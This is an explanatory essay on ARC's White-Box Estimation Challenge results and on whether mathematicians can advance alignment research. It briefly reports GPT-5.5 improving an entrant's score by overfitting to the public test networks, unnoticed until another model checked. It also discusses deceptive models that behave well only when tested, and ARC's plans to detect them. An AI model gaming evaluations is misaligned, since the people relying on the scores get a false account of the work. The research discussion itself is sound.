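*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial account that a participant wrote with AI help, is the fullest description of the entries. It describes a sampling-free entry that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% at the last layer, but was still about eight times less accurate than using the evenly spread inputs on the same networks. Some of the stronger sampling entries also used part of the mechanistic approach, correcting their samples with approximate calculations of the early layers.

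AIcrowd removed two suspiciously good scores at the end of the phase. The entry that then ranked first had a public score about 35 times better than the sampling reference, and its author had not published the method as of August.

AI systems did much of the entrants' work. One entrant reported using billions of tokens and not editing a line of code by hand. GPT-5.5 improved another entrant's score by fitting the program to the public test networks, which the entrant discovered only by asking a different model to check. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offered separate prizes, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the method from which ARC learned the most. ARC was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code that a language model had optimised.

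The organisers agreed that sampling had done best. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that they made the new networks wider and shallower to help methods based on cumulants. The new networks were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, so their ratio of depth to width was an eighth of that in Phase 1. jamesrahenry had compared a basic mechanistic method with plain random sampling and found them about even on the Phase 1 networks. At a width of 1,024, the mechanistic method stayed ahead to a depth of at least about 48 layers. The change therefore favoured ARC's approach over plain sampling, though entrants had already found much better ways to sample.

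Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for the best score, and closed on 17 October. AIcrowd required entrants to run all their computation through its operation counter, because Phase 1 had let them use outside code. A participant wrote on its forum that the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. The ranking depends on a private rerun with new networks, so the public leaderboard can't show whether a mechanistic method won.

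## Does talent for mathematics carry over to alignment research?

Whether mathematicians can do ARC's research well is a separate question from whether that research helps AI safety. A number theorist might do everything ARC asks of her and still contribute nothing to AI safety if ARC has chosen the wrong problems. Much of the public argument treats the two questions as one.

### Whether theorists can do the work

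A well-known objection to hiring proven geniuses is point 40 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who had by then spent 21 years on the problem, was writing about people with "nice legible accomplishments" in fields where anyone can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. He gave three reasons to doubt them:

- They might not do equally great work without that quick feedback.
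- They chose a field where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
- They probably lack whatever unusual ability alignment requires, simply because it is rare.

Yudkowsky concluded that funders could not pay such people $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He thought they would probably not know where the real difficulties lay, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad unless he judged everything himself.

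The worry about feedback applies strongly to olympiad medals, because contestants know that a solution exists, that finding it takes hours rather than years, and that a marker will soon score their attempt. The worry about rarity is weaker because it applies equally to anyone else ARC might hire.

Yudkowsky also conceded that very able people are more likely to make a core contribution than someone off the street, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and have done the reading. The doctoral students who visit ARC fit that description fairly well. He wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people entering string theory would have gone into alignment instead. He seems to object to paying for reputations more than he doubts the value of mathematical ability.

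Interest in alignment may be harder to buy than mathematical talent. When a reader asked Yudkowsky about hiring Terence Tao, he said he would gladly pay Tao to work on alignment. But his advisers always told him that money does not get people of that calibre to work on problems that don't interest them, and he said the approach had already failed with university professors.

Christiano replied to the list in the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He disputed the assumption that alignment researchers must work without feedback, though he did not directly address the point about geniuses. He agreed that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so practical necessity would not force anyone to solve it in time. The highest-level questions would therefore depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. But he thought researchers could still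 learn a lot from small models of alignment failures and from theoretical questions that they could state but not yet answer. He also thought Yudkowsky's lack of success showed little about how hard alignment is, because society had spent so little effort on it.

Christiano mentioned in passing that a mathematician's intuitions can come entirely from proving things, without data. ARC more or less relies on this. It takes a vague aim, such as understanding why a network behaves well, and looks for a statement that somebody could refute. Theorists at ARC therefore get roughly the same feedback as theorists elsewhere. The ELK game produced counterexamples, the White-Box contest produced scores, and an OpenAI model disproved one of ARC's conjectures.

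*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is by a visitor who had found ELK sensible as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments. The newer agenda gave the visitor something to work on within a two-week stay. The visitor reported enjoying the problems but not solving them. ARC's publications are better evidence, since a number theorist and a statistical physicist are among the joint first authors on its result about random networks.

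Theorists can do the work ARC sets, but deciding what work to set is a different skill, and it seems to carry over less well. David Matolcsi recalls in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that soon after joining in October 2023 he volunteered to write up ARC's plans for the public. He kept putting it off until he understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plans, and he still didn't understand this when he left in January 2025. His difficulty may have come from the plans as much as from him.

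### Physicists and medallists

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth complains that the field recruits too few people with serious technical training, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint. He compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth explained the pattern with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on something easier and has results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, it fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. He also thought many people flinch from the hard part as soon as they see it, then find a reason to study a simplified version.

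His remedy was to recruit people who can see how to start on the hard problems, which in his experience meant people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. The student clubs that supplied many recruits mostly attracted ordinary science undergraduates. He explained in the comments that he valued physicists less for raw intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know. Someone who knows many tools is more likely to notice that an alignment problem resembles another problem and to borrow a method from it.

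This is close to how ARC arrived at cumulant propagation and became interested in permanents. But Wentworth offered little evidence beyond his own impressions, including his impression of the attendees at one theory conference. A later reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people could solve. Another commenter doubted that physics postdocs have the right temperament, arguing that a field without settled concepts needs people who will tolerate years of confusion, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity.

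A commenter involved in selecting people for ML4Good, a series of AI safety training camps, replied that the field had more or less tried Wentworth's idea and that it hadn't worked. About two years earlier, the commenter had looked for recruits mainly on the basis of raw intellect, seeking out IMO medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The commenter built a symposium for them around corrigibility, the problem of making an AI system accept correction. Different people stayed in the field. They were motivated, reasoned carefully, posted their work online, had ties to effective altruism and had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning.

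The report deserves some weight because hardly anyone else has described trying this, but it doesn't prove much. The organiser did not say how many medallists came, how many stayed or what counted as success, and admitted that the recruits may have been too young. There was no comparison group. Some of the traits that supposedly predicted success, such as having read the Sequences, also indicate that someone already belongs to the community judging success. A symposium on a vague problem is a poor test of whether a medallist would do well with a salary, an adviser and a well-posed question. One person who replied disputed that the field had tested the idea and said the French groups involved had never tried to recruit doctoral students.

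### A theorist looking for problems

As a second piece of evidence, the same organiser said that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had spent two years at OpenAI without really helping AI safety. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2025) described recent progress in the field as almost entirely empirical, and worried that trial and error would stop working against a superintelligence. But after a few years of asking what theorists could do about it, he still had no "systematic answer", only a collection of separate problems where theory had helped or might help.

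Aaronson's best-known contribution is a watermark for text from language models. A model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. He replaced some of that randomness with the output of a secret function, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but lets anyone with the key detect the pattern later. OpenAI never deployed it, though Google DeepMind uses something very similar. Some of his alignment colleagues told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about catching students who cheat.

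OpenAI's alignment team had mainly hoped for help with debate, in which a weak but trustworthy judge tries to get the truth out of a powerful AI system. Complexity theory has famous theorems about weak verifiers and powerful provers. But these theorems all start from a precise mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one. Aaronson suspected that writing such a statement was about 90% of the problem.

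He had the ability but lacked good questions, and his group in Texas now asks alignment researchers to send some. ARC's supply of precise problems is therefore more valuable than it looks, provided they are the right problems.

### Whether the work helps

Many people doubt that talent for mathematics carries over to alignment research. The reader who questioned ARC's open problems in 2023 pointed out that the 2022 paper on heuristic estimators covered machine learning only in a brief final appendix. The reader added that being unsolved doesn't make a problem worth working on, since many random mathematical statements are unsolved too.

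ARC replied by sketching an application, which assumes that a heuristic estimator exists. Suppose a slow but trusted checker can tell whether a model's action would be catastrophic. A developer could search for the kinds of situation in which the model is most likely to fail the check, use the estimator to quantify that likelihood, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. Ordinary training can only correct failures that turn up, but this method might also reduce failures far too rare to appear in any training set, including ones triggered by events that developers cannot stage in a laboratory.

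Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a broader criticism in 2023. He respected Christiano but described his research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". Deep learning had advanced through experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and he expected alignment to advance the same way. He wanted excellent machine learning researchers to work on it, and many more of them than the roughly 300 people then in the field.

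"Proofs" was the wrong word, because ARC thought proofs were hopeless and had turned to heuristic arguments instead. The rest of the criticism has held up reasonably well. ARC has yet to explain a trained network with 432 parameters, and developers already use empirical methods on their best models every day.

Christiano now grants much of this. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that most alignment work should go into building scientific understanding, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and presents ARC as the best single backup for that case. By his estimate, ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which is a small reduction overall but a large one for a team of about five.

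### What a former insider doubted

Matolcsi made the most detailed case against the agenda. He wrote that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and the weights contain no further explanation. ARC would have to accept such facts as given. But if it accepts too many, it might also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we test it", which would be true of a deceptive model too. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts ARC should accept without explanation.

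A related problem was how to direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and use up its computing budget before it reached the part of the network that was planning deception.

An ARC researcher first replied that a working theory of heuristic arguments would be useful even without the full plan, then conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the question of unexplained facts. In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, answered that ARC had once been willing to treat even "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. ARC now holds that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation, and allows brute facts only about data from the outside world.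 On this view, ARC should be able to calculate how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing many games.

To address the budgeting problem, ARC now looks for a single explanation of the whole network instead of one for each behaviour. This explanation should be about as long as the network's list of weights, and an estimator can then use it to answer typical questions. It leaves out unimportant details, which the estimator handles by computing for longer.

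These are better answers than ARC had in 2025, mainly because they would be easier to disprove. As the reply admits, they also make the agenda more ambitious and move the difficulty to its early stages.

### The five parts of the plan

Winer set out those stages for ARC in June 2026. The plan needs:

1. Estimators that predict a network's behaviour from its weights. ARC has these for wide random networks.
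2. A way to spot structure as training adds it, and to pass it to the estimator as advice. Winer thinks good small examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.
3. A way to handle real-world inputs, which developers know only through examples. Within a few months this went from a problem ARC could not approach to a set of definite technical questions that it hasn't got round to.
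4. Something to align the model to, meaning a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world. ARC won't be able to test ideas about this for years.
5. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer lists it as optional.

That last part was ARC's main goal in 2022, when it wanted to distinguish a safe diamond from a doctored picture of one. Winer now writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture. He cannot begin to say how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The plan can go ahead without it, by training a model until its estimated chance of catastrophe is low enough, but that depends even more on finding structure.

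ARC wants to record a neural network's structure as it forms during training, because the finished network might be too scrambled for anyone to work out its goals from its weights.

Those notes have to be short, and Neyman asked Aaronson whether short notes are always enough. If x is everything that went into training and f(x) is the trained model, the question is whether there is always a digest of x, about as long as the model, that lets someone quickly compute anything they could have computed quickly from x.

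Aaronson found a possible counterexample. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, let x be a number much longer than N, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for some fixed b. Anyone who has x can quickly find the remainder for cˣ, for any other suitable c. A short digest of x, the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), would work equally well. But nobody knows how to compute that digest, or any other that works, without first factoring N. The example is artificial, and a quantum computer could factor N, so it is weak evidence about real training. It does show that an outsider could do useful work on ARC's agenda starting from a question one paragraph long.

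In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Aaronson is also sceptical of the no-coincidence conjecture, a formal relative of that belief. He suspects that when a network has a wildly unlikely property, the reason may usually be one that nobody could ever understand. He still likes the question, because we would learn something from either answer about how far interpretability can go.

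Theorists have made the most progress on the part of the plan that already looked like mathematics. This resembles Wentworth's example of the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because it is easier to see there. ARC argues that the estimators have to come first, and that it will not be able to fool itself for long. Christiano sees a significant chance that, if the agenda is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of August 2026.

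### When AI can do the mathematics

Automation may also have changed who does the work by then. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and that he wants to speed this up. He expects AI to be slower to take over strategic decisions and conceptual research, where its output may remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term.

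A model settled ARC's failed conjecture about sampling errors, which fits that division. This makes olympiad skills in particular less valuable, since AI is now best at self-contained problems with definite answers. It also weakens the case for hiring people who know nothing about alignment, because if ARC can state a problem precisely enough to give it to a visiting physicist, it can probably give it to a model as well.

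That leaves people to choose the problems and judge whether a solution matters. Tao expects something similar for mathematics as a whole, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He warns of more proofs than anyone can review, and thinks mathematicians will still have to decide which results are important and what research is for. ARC finds this kind of judgement hard to test for, and Matolcsi found it hard to learn on the job. AI may soon be capable of it too.

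ARC still wants human theorists, and said in August that it would open another hiring round for researchers within a few months. It will have to compete for them. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) reports that one mathematician left academia for OpenAI on the day he won a Fields Medal.
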